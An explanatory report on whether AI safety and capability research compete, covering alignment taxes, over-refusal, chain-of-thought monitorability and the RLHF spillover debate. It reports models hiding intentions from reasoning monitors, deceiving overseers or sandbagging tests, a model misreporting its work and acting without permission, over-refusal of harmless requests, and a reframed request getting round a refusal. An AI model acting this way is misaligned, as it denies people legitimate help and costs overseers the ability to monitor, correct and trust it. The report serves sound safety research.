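# Can AI Capabilities and AI Safety Advance Together? The Arguments, the Evidence and the Position of Government Science Funders

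## What safety, capability and a trade-off between them mean

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) aims to build systems that can do more and to make those systems less likely to cause serious harm. Both aims draw on the same people, money and computers. Public science agencies, including the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of AI research outside defence, often describe the two aims as advancing together. Critics answer that they compete for researchers, computing power and time, and that much work done in the name of safety makes AI systems more powerful. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because "advancing together" can mean several things, some of which are compatible with fierce competition between the aims.

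### The basic terms

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do. Researchers measure them by performance on tasks, whether or not anyone wants the result. For example, a model that writes working malware is more capable than one whose malware crashes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with contributions from over 100 experts, ties capabilities to specific conditions. This matters because performance is uneven. As of February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still miscount the objects in a picture.

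AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. People define its scope differently. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) starts with a broad definition, that nothing bad should happen as a result of training or deploying a model, and then narrows the subject to technical means of preventing large-scale harm. A project to make hospital software more dependable is safety research under the broad definition but may not be under the narrow one, so two funders with identical portfolios can report very different safety budgets.

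Deployment means making a system available for use, either by outside customers or within the company that developed it. Adoption means that people actually use it. If a hospital installs a program that reads scans but the radiologists ignore it, the hospital has deployed the program but nobody has adopted it.

Alignment, the least settled of these terms, is the tendency of a system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper on competing priorities in alignment research, distinguish three meanings. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what its users want, and misaligned insofar as its output falls short of the most competent output possible. Under "social judiciousness", it is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", it is misaligned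 if it works towards undesirable effects in the real world, the extreme case being a system that escapes human control. Capability and alignment can conflict under the second and third meanings, but under the first it is nearly a tautology that they go together, because a more competent answer counts as a more aligned one.

### Harm from incompetence and harm from competence

Jha and colleagues distinguish between harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence. If a program that reads chest scans misses a tumour, the harm comes from incompetence, and a better program would miss fewer tumours. Competence is misdirected when a highly capable system pursues a goal that its developers never meant it to have. More skill then makes the harm worse, because the system gets better at planning, concealment and getting around the people who try to stop it. Deliberate misuse can also belong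 in this second category, because a fraudster gains more from a persuasive model than from a clumsy one.

An intervention that reduces one of the two harms can increase the other. *Position* gives the example of hallucination, in which language models present false information as fact. Researchers who worry about misinformation want to reduce it, but those who worry about takeover may object because the same fix makes the system more competent. A model with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, could be better able to deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform on a safety test. Whether capability progress is good for safety therefore depends on which harm is meant. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which deals with risks to humanity's survival, accordingly describes the overall effects of greater capability on safety as mixed.

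Neither half of the distinction is quite as tidy as it sounds.

As systems improve, incompetence causes less harm on a given task, other things equal, but total harm can still rise if the systems are used more. If an AI scan reader's error rate falls from 4% to 1% while hospitals go from using it on 1,000 scans a year to 10,000, the number of misread scans rises from 40 to 100. (Whether patients are worse off depends on who would have read the other 9,000.) A higher average score also does not guarantee dependable behaviour. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and injected technical faults. Accuracy rose a lot over those 24 months, but the study's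 overall reliability score rose only a little. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. However, the newest models broke the rules of a simulated customer-service job much less often than older ones. The study used only two sets of tasks, but its results are enough to rule out the claim that every kind of failure fades as benchmark scores rise.

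Harm from competence can grow with capability but does not have to. Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Capability research directly supplies only the first. Experts disagree widely about whether the other two will follow, and some consider loss of control implausible.

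It is also an open question which of the two will dominate when advanced systems fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by borrowing a standard decomposition from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Hägele and colleagues measure how inconsistent a model's failures are by the share of its total error that comes from variance rather than bias. If a model is asked the same question 30 times and picks the same wrong answer every time, the error is all bias, whereas if its wrong answers scatter, much of the error is variance. The share of variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning in every setting they measured. Larger models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their failures were as inconsistent or more so, though the trend on those questions was noisy. The researchers conclude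 that advanced systems on complex tasks are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

This evidence is suggestive and should lower confidence that more capable models are more single-minded. But the models date from 2025, and bias on a test question is only a rough proxy for a wrong goal, since a model can consistently make the same chemistry mistake without having a wrong goal. The tasks also had clear right answers. Where developers specify the training goal badly, Hägele and colleagues expect consistent error to become dominant as models improve.

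Even harm from incompetence can be severe if the system is in charge of something important. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error can have large consequences without any planning against human opposition.

### Three different trade-offs

A trade-off between two aims exists when getting more of one requires giving up some of the other. In arguments about AI safety, the word refers to at least three different situations, and people often use evidence about one to answer questions about another.

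Safety and capability can trade off within one model. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it worse at translation or lead it to refuse some harmless requests too. This loss is usually called the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by adding a safety measure to a model. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests expressing the performance part as the extra computing needed at the time of use to match the original model. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative, when safety training improves the model. The speaker in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* dislikes the term because it assumes that a developer who accepts the loss will then have an aligned system, whereas much of the work lies in finding out whether the system is safe.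 That objection is fair, because a method with no alignment tax is still no use if it doesn't make the model safer.

Within a research budget, a trade-off means that researchers, grants and computing time that go to safety are not available for capabilities, even if the finished model is both safer and better. The loss is easy to overlook because it is a project that nobody funded.

Safety work can delay a system without making it less capable. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, turning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into a model that followed instructions took about nine months, but later models took about three because the team could reuse code and data.

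How much each trade-off matters depends on the kind of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date, and describes a hypothetical contest in which the first system past some threshold gains a decisive advantage. In that contest, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. In an economy that changes over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but a small permanent handicap in performance or cost could make a project fail.

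### Complements, substitutes and a worked example

Economists call two activities complements when more of one raises the value or productivity of the other, as with roads and cars. Two activities are substitutes when more of one lowers the value of the other, usually because each can do the other's job. Trains and buses on the same route are mostly substitutes. Complements can still compete for the same budget, since a town that spends its last million on roads cannot spend it on cars.

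An invented laboratory makes the point with numbers. It has 100 units of effort and puts 95 into capabilities and 5 into safety. Safety work has some capability spillover, meaning a gain in general capabilities from research done for safety: each safety unit yields half as much capability as a capability unit. The laboratory's effective capability effort is therefore

95 + 0.5 × 5 = 97.5

Suppose the laboratory now moves 5 more units from capabilities to safety. Its effective capability effort falls by about 2.6%, to 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 95. Safety work helps capabilities, but the two aims still compete at the margin because the same units would have helped capabilities more in their old use. In general, if a unit of safety work yields *k* times as much capability as a unit of capability work, each unit moved to safety reduces effective capability effort by 1 − *k* units.

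| Capability yield of a safety unit (*k*) | 5 units on safety | 10 units on safety | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 90 | −5.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 95 | −2.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 101 | 102 | +1.0% |

With no spillover, the laboratory loses all the capability progress that the shifted effort would have produced. With a spillover greater than one, moving effort to safety raises capability, so the two goals do not conflict. But a laboratory that cared only about capabilities would do this anyway, so it is unclear why a public funder should pay for it in the name of safety. One possible reason is that the gains go mostly to other laboratories. A spillover this large also encourages what critics call safetywashing, presenting a general capability gain as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) advises safety researchers to work instead on properties that do not improve automatically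 as models grow.

A growing budget hides this trade-off. If the laboratory receives 5 extra units and spends them on safety, its effective capability effort rises from 97.5 to 100 and its safety effort doubles. Had it spent them on capabilities, effective capability effort would have risen to 102.5. An agency that watches only the totals will correctly see both efforts rise, while a critic who considers the alternative use of the money will correctly see a loss of 2.5 units of effective capability effort.

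Strictly speaking, the example contains a spillover but no complementarity in producing capability, because each safety unit adds the same amount however much capability work there is. Suppose instead that each safety unit makes all capability work 2% more productive, say because better monitoring catches failed experiments early. Then 5 safety units give 95 × 1.10 = 104.5, and 10 give 90 × 1.20 = 108. Capability peaks at 25 safety units, with 75 × 1.50 = 112.5. Beyond that point, adding safety units reduces capability again, to 100 at 50 units, so even true complements can compete once there is enough of one of them. These figures are hypothetical and leave out how much harm the safety work prevents, which is the reason for doing it.

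### The two views at their strongest

On the complementary view, safety is part of what it means for a technology to work. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on why safety researchers and AI companies get along, compares capability and safety work to building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. People will not give important work to a system they cannot trust, so safety research makes capabilities more valuable. Progress in capabilities also helps safety research, because some safety problems cannot be studied properly until the relevant systems exist. A contributor to the online discussion *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* gives the example of a model's understanding of other minds, which may be essential for alignment and may require further progress in capabilities.

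On the competing view, what matters is the gap between capability and safety, which can widen even when both advance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model of this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on nearly all cognitive tasks. In the model, safety research extends the range of capability that people can handle safely, while capability research makes the most advanced systems more capable. The danger begins when those systems exceed that range. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have only half as long to study the safety of each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Fierce competition also draws people and computers away from safety research. People who believe that unaligned AI could end the world, and that nobody yet knows how to align it, conclude that delay offers the best chance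 of avoiding catastrophe.

The halving argument is weaker if each new generation of AI also makes safety researchers much faster. The aeroplane comparison is limited too, because engineers can see that a plane has crashed and learn from the wreckage, but a system that hides its aims gives them no such lesson. The complementary view is therefore most convincing for harms that a system causes through incompetence, while the competing view is most convincing for harms that come from its competence.

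A more modest position is that the aims conflict in theory but rarely in practice. Jha and colleagues consider this objection to their paper and concede much of it. For instance, filtering dangerous or biased material out of training data may improve several kinds of safety with little loss of useful capabilities. But they reply that a claim of broad complementarity needs positive arguments, which they have not found in the published literature. Their own case for conflict is also conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to determine how often a method that reduces hallucination also strengthens the abilities a system would need for deception.

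## Whether making a model safer makes it less capable

Safety training makes some models worse at other tasks, leaves others about as good as before and improves a few. The effect depends on the model's size, the kind of training and the test used.

### How safety training changes a model

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. Developers first set these numbers through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Pretraining gives the model a great deal of information but no particular tendency to help anyone. A pretrained model may follow a question with more questions, and it will continue a guide to bomb-making as readily as a recipe for soup.

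Safety training adjusts the same weights. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also penalise the model for answering too differently from how it did before RLHF.

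One way safety training can reduce capability is by making the model forget other skills. A model has no separate weights for safety, so a change that makes refusals more likely may also disturb the weights it uses to translate French. If the safety examples contain no French, nothing in the training restores them.

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones, because it has to infer from a short text whether a request is dangerous. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about killing people may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The model still knows the answer, so this loss is easier to reverse than forgetting.

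Safety training poses a further risk for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (their chain of thought) before they answer and tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. If the safety examples contain one line of thought followed by a refusal, a model may learn to think briefly about everything, including hard problems.

Some safety measures don't change a model's weights but add computation when it runs, such as a second model that checks each action. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, safety monitoring increases OpenAI's computing overhead during development by 20%. With a fixed computing budget, that overhead would leave a developer able to run only about 83% (1/1.2) as much of everything else.

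### Measuring the loss

For any one capability test, the performance part of the alignment tax is

Alignment tax = score without the safety measure − score with it, at equal compute

A positive number is a loss and a negative number is a gain. The condition about compute matters for measures that add work at run time. Suppose a model scores 80% with or without a monitor, and the monitor adds 20% to the computing used. The tax appears to be zero, but if the unmonitored model could have reached 82% by using that extra computing for longer reasoning, the tax is 2 points.

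*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which presents a safety-training method for reasoning models, uses a similar definition but counts the tax as zero whenever the score holds steady or improves. This hides the gains that do occur. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer to an empirical question.

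Alignment can appear to raise or lower a model's capability depending on the test. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two small models with an adjustable setting for the strength of alignment. The training reward favoured helpful, honest and harmless answers. The table gives the models' scores at settings 0 and 2, and the tax calculated from the formula.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, at 0 | At 2 | Tax | Qwen2.5 7B, at 0 | At 2 | Tax |
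|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.78 | 60.01 | −0.23 | 71.39 | 69.31 | 2.08 |
| Knowledge, in Chinese (CMMLU) | 47.56 | 48.04 | −0.48 | 81.84 | 80.49 | 1.35 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.01 | 54.74 | 2.27 | 82.22 | 65.50 | 16.72 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.29 | 61.07 | −6.78 | 56.37 | 61.05 | −4.68 |

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* describes the decrease in reasoning ability as slight. That is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost a fifth of its mathematics score. Averaged over the four tests, Llama gained 1.3 points and Qwen lost 3.9, so a researcher who reported only averages would reach opposite conclusions about the same procedure depending on the model. Part of Qwen's drop may reflect a change in how the model lays out its answers, which can lower automatic scores, rather than worse arithmetic.

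### The early results

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of the alignment tax, according to the literature review in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The team, at the AI developer Anthropic, used models with up to 52 billion weights. Their main safety measure, a very light one, was to place sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each request. They also trained models to behave as if those conversations were always there. Neither step harmed the performance of the large models. This was encouraging, but it was little evidence of how heavier training would affect performance.

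Heavier training did cause losses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension, choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, and translating French to English.

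The most effective fix was to mix pretraining into RLHF. The researchers also rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text of the kind it had originally learned from. This reduced the performance losses on all of these benchmarks, and the model then beat GPT-3 on the passage endings, though it still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model worked less well. This pattern is consistent with forgetting, since training on the original kind of text helped more than limiting how far the model could change.

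Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, then found that the effect on capability depends on the model's size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they gave similar training to models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion weights. The small models did worse on a wide range of tests after the training, a loss the team called a severe "alignment tax". The models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights improved on tests that gave them no worked examples and did as well as before on tests that gave them a few.

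The tax must depend on the training recipe and the tests as well as on model size, because InstructGPT's losses appeared in a model with 175 billion weights, more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest. Results from GPT-4 show that a tax can fall on a property that exam scores do not measure. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's average on multiple-choice exam questions at 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it, which is no meaningful difference. However, the later training damaged the model's calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right.

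Researchers have since looked for better ways to limit these losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes work by Lin and colleagues, who again found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they compared, model merging worked best, though some loss remained. Model merging combines the weights of different versions of a model, for instance by averaging those from before and after safety training.

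### Reasoning models

The problem returned when developers began to train models to reason at length. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave a reasoning model further safety training with one of two datasets. One dataset paired harmful requests with long chains of thought, and the other paired them with a single short thought and a refusal. The short refusals made the model safer but damaged its reasoning more.

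This looks like evidence that brief safety examples train a model to stop reasoning, but the length of the examples may matter less than their content and how closely they resemble what the model would have written itself. Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, got a better balance between safety and reasoning with shorter reasoning traces.

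Several methods reportedly reduce or remove the loss. Some teams change the data, for example by taking safety reasoning from an existing reasoning model and filtering it for quality. Others change the algorithm, for example by freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning while safety training adjusts the rest. *SAVeR$^2$* combines both approaches. The model first learns to reason about safety from examples, then trains on selected cases of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can check. The stated aim is to improve safety without any loss of general capability.

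These claims deserve some caution because the people who invent a method usually also choose the tests. A method can preserve the mathematics and programming scores that most papers report and still reduce performance in areas that nobody measured. Much of the published evidence also comes from small, openly available models. Still, the evidence establishes that how much capability a model loses depends heavily on the technique, so a large loss in one experiment may reflect crude training rather than an unavoidable conflict.

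Capability training can also undo safety. According to the same 2026 review, Li and colleagues found that training a model on examples of reasoning can severely damage its safety. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar pattern without any retraining. When models from the Qwen3 family reasoned for longer, they solved ordinary logic problems more accurately, but altered inputs also broke their alignment more often. In other ordinary models, prompts that triggered deep reasoning lowered safety under every type of attack the researchers tried. A developer who measures only the capability lost in safety training will not detect when gains in capability reduce safety.

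### Refusing harmless requests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built a test called *XSTest* to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when run with its standard safety instructions. It refused far fewer without those instructions, so much of the over-refusal came from a paragraph of text that anyone could edit.

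*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not. Models that refused a larger share of toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation close to 0.9 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). The models in both studies are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the products of late 2026. The difficulty remains, because a request for harmful information can be nearly identical to a request for help protecting against the harm.

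When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones will stop 950 harmful requests and 49,950 harmless ones. About 98% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. It may well be for advice on making a pathogen, but it probably isn't for advice on medication doses.

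A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A model that is better at telling the two apart can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones. If the filter blocked only 0.5% of harmless requests, it would turn away 4,995 of them and still catch the same 950 harmful requests. This skill is a capability, so improving it directly helps safety here.

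### The price of readable reasoning

A monitor, usually another AI model, can read a model's chain of thought and alert developers if it shows a plan to cheat. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this requires the incriminating part of the reasoning to appear in the text, in a form the monitor can read, whenever the model needs to reason to carry out a harmful action. Researchers call this property monitorability, and they have used "monitorability tax" for two different drawbacks of preserving it.

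*CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes training agents with a reward that included the verdict of a monitor reading their written reasoning. Light use of this signal made the agents both more capable and better aligned, but under heavy use they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating at a significant rate. A developer who wants to keep relying on the written reasoning may therefore have to avoid strong training pressure on it, and so give up a possible improvement in the model.

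OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the phrase for extra computation at run time. OpenAI trained a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and programming, and varied how long each one reasoned. A small model that reasoned for a long time could match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One plausible reason is that a larger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

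The small model needs more computing to match the large one. If the developer used that computing to let the large model reason for longer, the large model would score slightly higher. OpenAI describes this loss of capability as small. However, it trained each model only once, and one of the medium-sized models fell well off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, and the comparison did not include the extra time that users might have to wait.

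Developers may have to give up more in future to keep models monitorable. In December 2025 OpenAI found, from two large training runs, that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not noticeably reduce monitorability. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) were less optimistic in a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how far models can control what they write. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase their control over what they write. These measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. Developers would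 then have to accept smaller models or longer reasoning to keep the same degree of oversight.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a method for training a model to keep more information about its output in its chain of thought. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately degraded. It also made the behaviour of undamaged models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks.

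OpenAI has also proposed a rule to protect readable reasoning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a major reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. The rule gives up some useful information, because a grader without that access cannot penalise a correct answer that the model reached by a bad method.

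This guideline is for future training and does not describe everything OpenAI has done. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer, from a safety research organisation outside OpenAI, mostly agreed with the company's analysis of the consequences.

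### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

Better techniques might shrink all of these losses in capability. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether a conflict would remain even for an ideal adviser. In their opening example, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. When the researchers posed as the worried target and asked what strategies a hostile coworker might use, it gave a list that a bully could use just as well.

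Their model is a game between a defender and an attacker, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Both know the rules and the payoffs, but neither has enough computing power to find the best plan unaided. The AI can find it. The theorem states that three conditions cannot all hold:

1. The AI always gives the defender enough information to compute her best plan.
2. In at least one game, the AI does not give the attacker enough information to compute his.
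3. The AI cannot tell the players apart, so both can read and understand the same advice.

A small invented game shows why. A defender can guard a bank or a shop, and an attacker picks one of them to rob. An unguarded bank costs the defender 3, an unguarded shop costs her 1, and a guarded target costs nothing. Her best plan is to guard the bank with the probability *p* that makes both targets equally attractive:

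3(1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* = 3/4

The attacker's best plan is to rob the bank with the probability *q* that leaves the defender indifferent about which target to guard:

3*q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1/4

Anyone can solve a game this small. In very large games, finding either plan from scratch belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe they cannot split efficiently among many processors. But once the defender's plan is published, the attacker can identify his best responses to it and find his own plan by solving a set of linear equations, which is a much easier kind of problem. The proof assumes that he can solve at least problems of that kind and any problem the defender can solve, so help that gives the defender her full plan also lets the attacker find his.

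Any two of the conditions can be met together if the attacker cannot solve the games without help. The AI can advise the defender in private, publish its advice and accept that the attacker will use it, or stay silent.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns what the players can compute and does not measure damage. In the bank game, a defender who follows her best plan loses 3/4 on average, no matter how much the attacker knows. The theorem also counts an AI as helpful only if its help is perfect in every game, so it leaves open how much help an AI would have to withhold to avoid serious harm. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that their computational model makes this hard to assess.

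Their second model, in which the players lack information instead of computing power, gives more varied results. In one game, two players search for treasure hidden in one of two places. Telling only the defender where it is raises her expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, but telling both players leaves it at 1/2. In another game, the AI can raise the defender's payoff to 3/4, at the attacker's expense, by publicly revealing some facts and withholding others, whereas revealing everything leaves it at 1/2. Selective public advice can therefore sometimes favour the defender, though working out what to reveal can be very hard.

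An honest and well-informed AI can even hurt the person it is designed to help. In a further game, where the players' interests are not strictly opposed, an attacker does not know whether the defender is strong or weak and settles for a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. If an AI can truthfully announce the defender's strength, it will always do so when the defender is strong. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, and the defender's average payoff falls to −3.5.

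The assumptions only partly fit deployed systems. Most requests do not come from one side of a fight, and the researchers chose adversarial games because they make helpfulness and harm easy to define. Real systems are also far from all-knowing. The third condition is partly false in practice, because developers can vet their users, look at account history or ask follow-up questions. Mattsson and colleagues note that developers already give some of their most advanced models only to approved organisations at first. These methods have limits, since an attacker can imitate a defender and identity checks reduce users' privacy. The theorem fits best where an anonymous user asks a public chatbot for security advice that is equally useful for attack and defence.

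Even there, the AI keeps all its ability, and the theorem limits only how much of it a developer can offer to anonymous users without also helping attackers. Other theoretical work examines how much safety is achievable at all. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses systems in which training makes bad outputs rarer but rules none of them out, so filters with limited computing power have to catch those that remain.

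### When safety training makes a better product

A good reply to much of this evidence is that reliability and instruction-following are capabilities too, and the usual benchmarks don't measure them. InstructGPT is the classic example of a safer model that would have been more capable at office work, even though its scores on some public tests fell. The contractors who judged its answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When asked to answer only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

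A recent decision at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. The company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its work is both a poor product and a dangerous one, so commercial and safety motives coincided, although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that safety requirements slow releases.

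The reply works best for faults that customers notice and suffer from. It is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, because a person who wants to write a fraudulent email gains nothing from a refusal. Training a model to follow instructions can make such harm worse. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be respectful, it produced less toxic text than GPT-3, but when they told it to be toxic, it produced much more than GPT-3 did.

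## How safety research and capability research feed each other

RLHF began partly as safety research and became part of how companies build commercial chatbots, so it is the standard example in debates about whether safety research speeds up AI as a whole. That question is separate from whether safety research makes a particular model better or worse. Capability research also helps safety research, because more capable models give researchers more realistic failures to study, and some models now run safety experiments themselves.

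### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and explained why in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible way to align advanced AI is for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge a system's actions by their likely consequences and train it towards the actions they rate highly. RLHF is the basic form of this strategy. Christiano expected it to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it has a chance to do harm. But the remedies he had in mind, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Researchers had to get RLHF working before they could build the remedies or show sceptics where RLHF fails.

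Critics object that RLHF also removed an obstacle to selling language models, which drew money and competitors into the field. The most detailed exchange is in the comments under the post, where Christiano argues mainly with a critic he calls Oliver. The case against RLHF depends on four claims, and Christiano disputes each to some degree.

According to the critic, RLHF made ChatGPT a success, since it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano gives more credit to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT for conversation and make it easy for the public to use, when few people had noticed how good language models already were. He compares two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and considers the difference real but modest. The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also offer Microsoft's Bing chatbot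 as a counterexample. It behaved so badly at first that one commenter called it economically unviable, and by an outside guess Microsoft had trained it with the best available substitute for RLHF. Both comparisons are uncertain because the commenters were partly guessing how the companies had trained these models.

The critic estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found this implausible, but the critic was counting AI investment broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. On that scale, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano accepted. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful per dollar as average AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards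 AGI. If the effect scales in proportion, Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks becomes three to ten weeks.

None of this counts against RLHF research if someone else would soon have developed the method. The critic notes that no capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Christiano replies that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done this or something equally good anyway. Another commenter argued that if others would have done the work anyway, Christiano's contribution achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. The reply in the thread was that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. That seems right, but timing affects the harms as well as the benefits. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived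 a year later, alignment researchers and companies that wanted to sell chatbots both gained a year.

The case against safety research that advances capabilities also depends on faster progress being bad for safety. Christiano thinks that most of the effective safety work will happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because only then can researchers observe the important failures. He argues that holding back a useful technique leads people to underestimate what AI can do, which makes progress more abrupt when they find out. He would prefer training runs for transformative systems to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since cheaper runs leave more room for a sudden increase in spending. A commenter answered that it would be better still not to rush, and that more advanced AI also helps reckless people.

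Both sides agree that the spillover was positive but disagree about its size. Christiano's "wild guess" is that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, as 0.3% of four years is about four days. The estimates of a few days and ten weeks are far apart, but whether RLHF research was worth doing depends mostly on whether learning from human judgements is a real first step towards aligning advanced systems. Christiano concedes that if the approach cannot work, most of the benefits he claims are not real.

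He also argues more generally that spillovers from safety research should be a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed it up. The history of language models partly supports this. A reply in the thread points out that the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, came from mainstream language researchers at Google, and that generative pretraining came from work at OpenAI unrelated to alignment. But a few spillovers could be large even if the average is small, and RLHF may be one of them.

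### Differential progress

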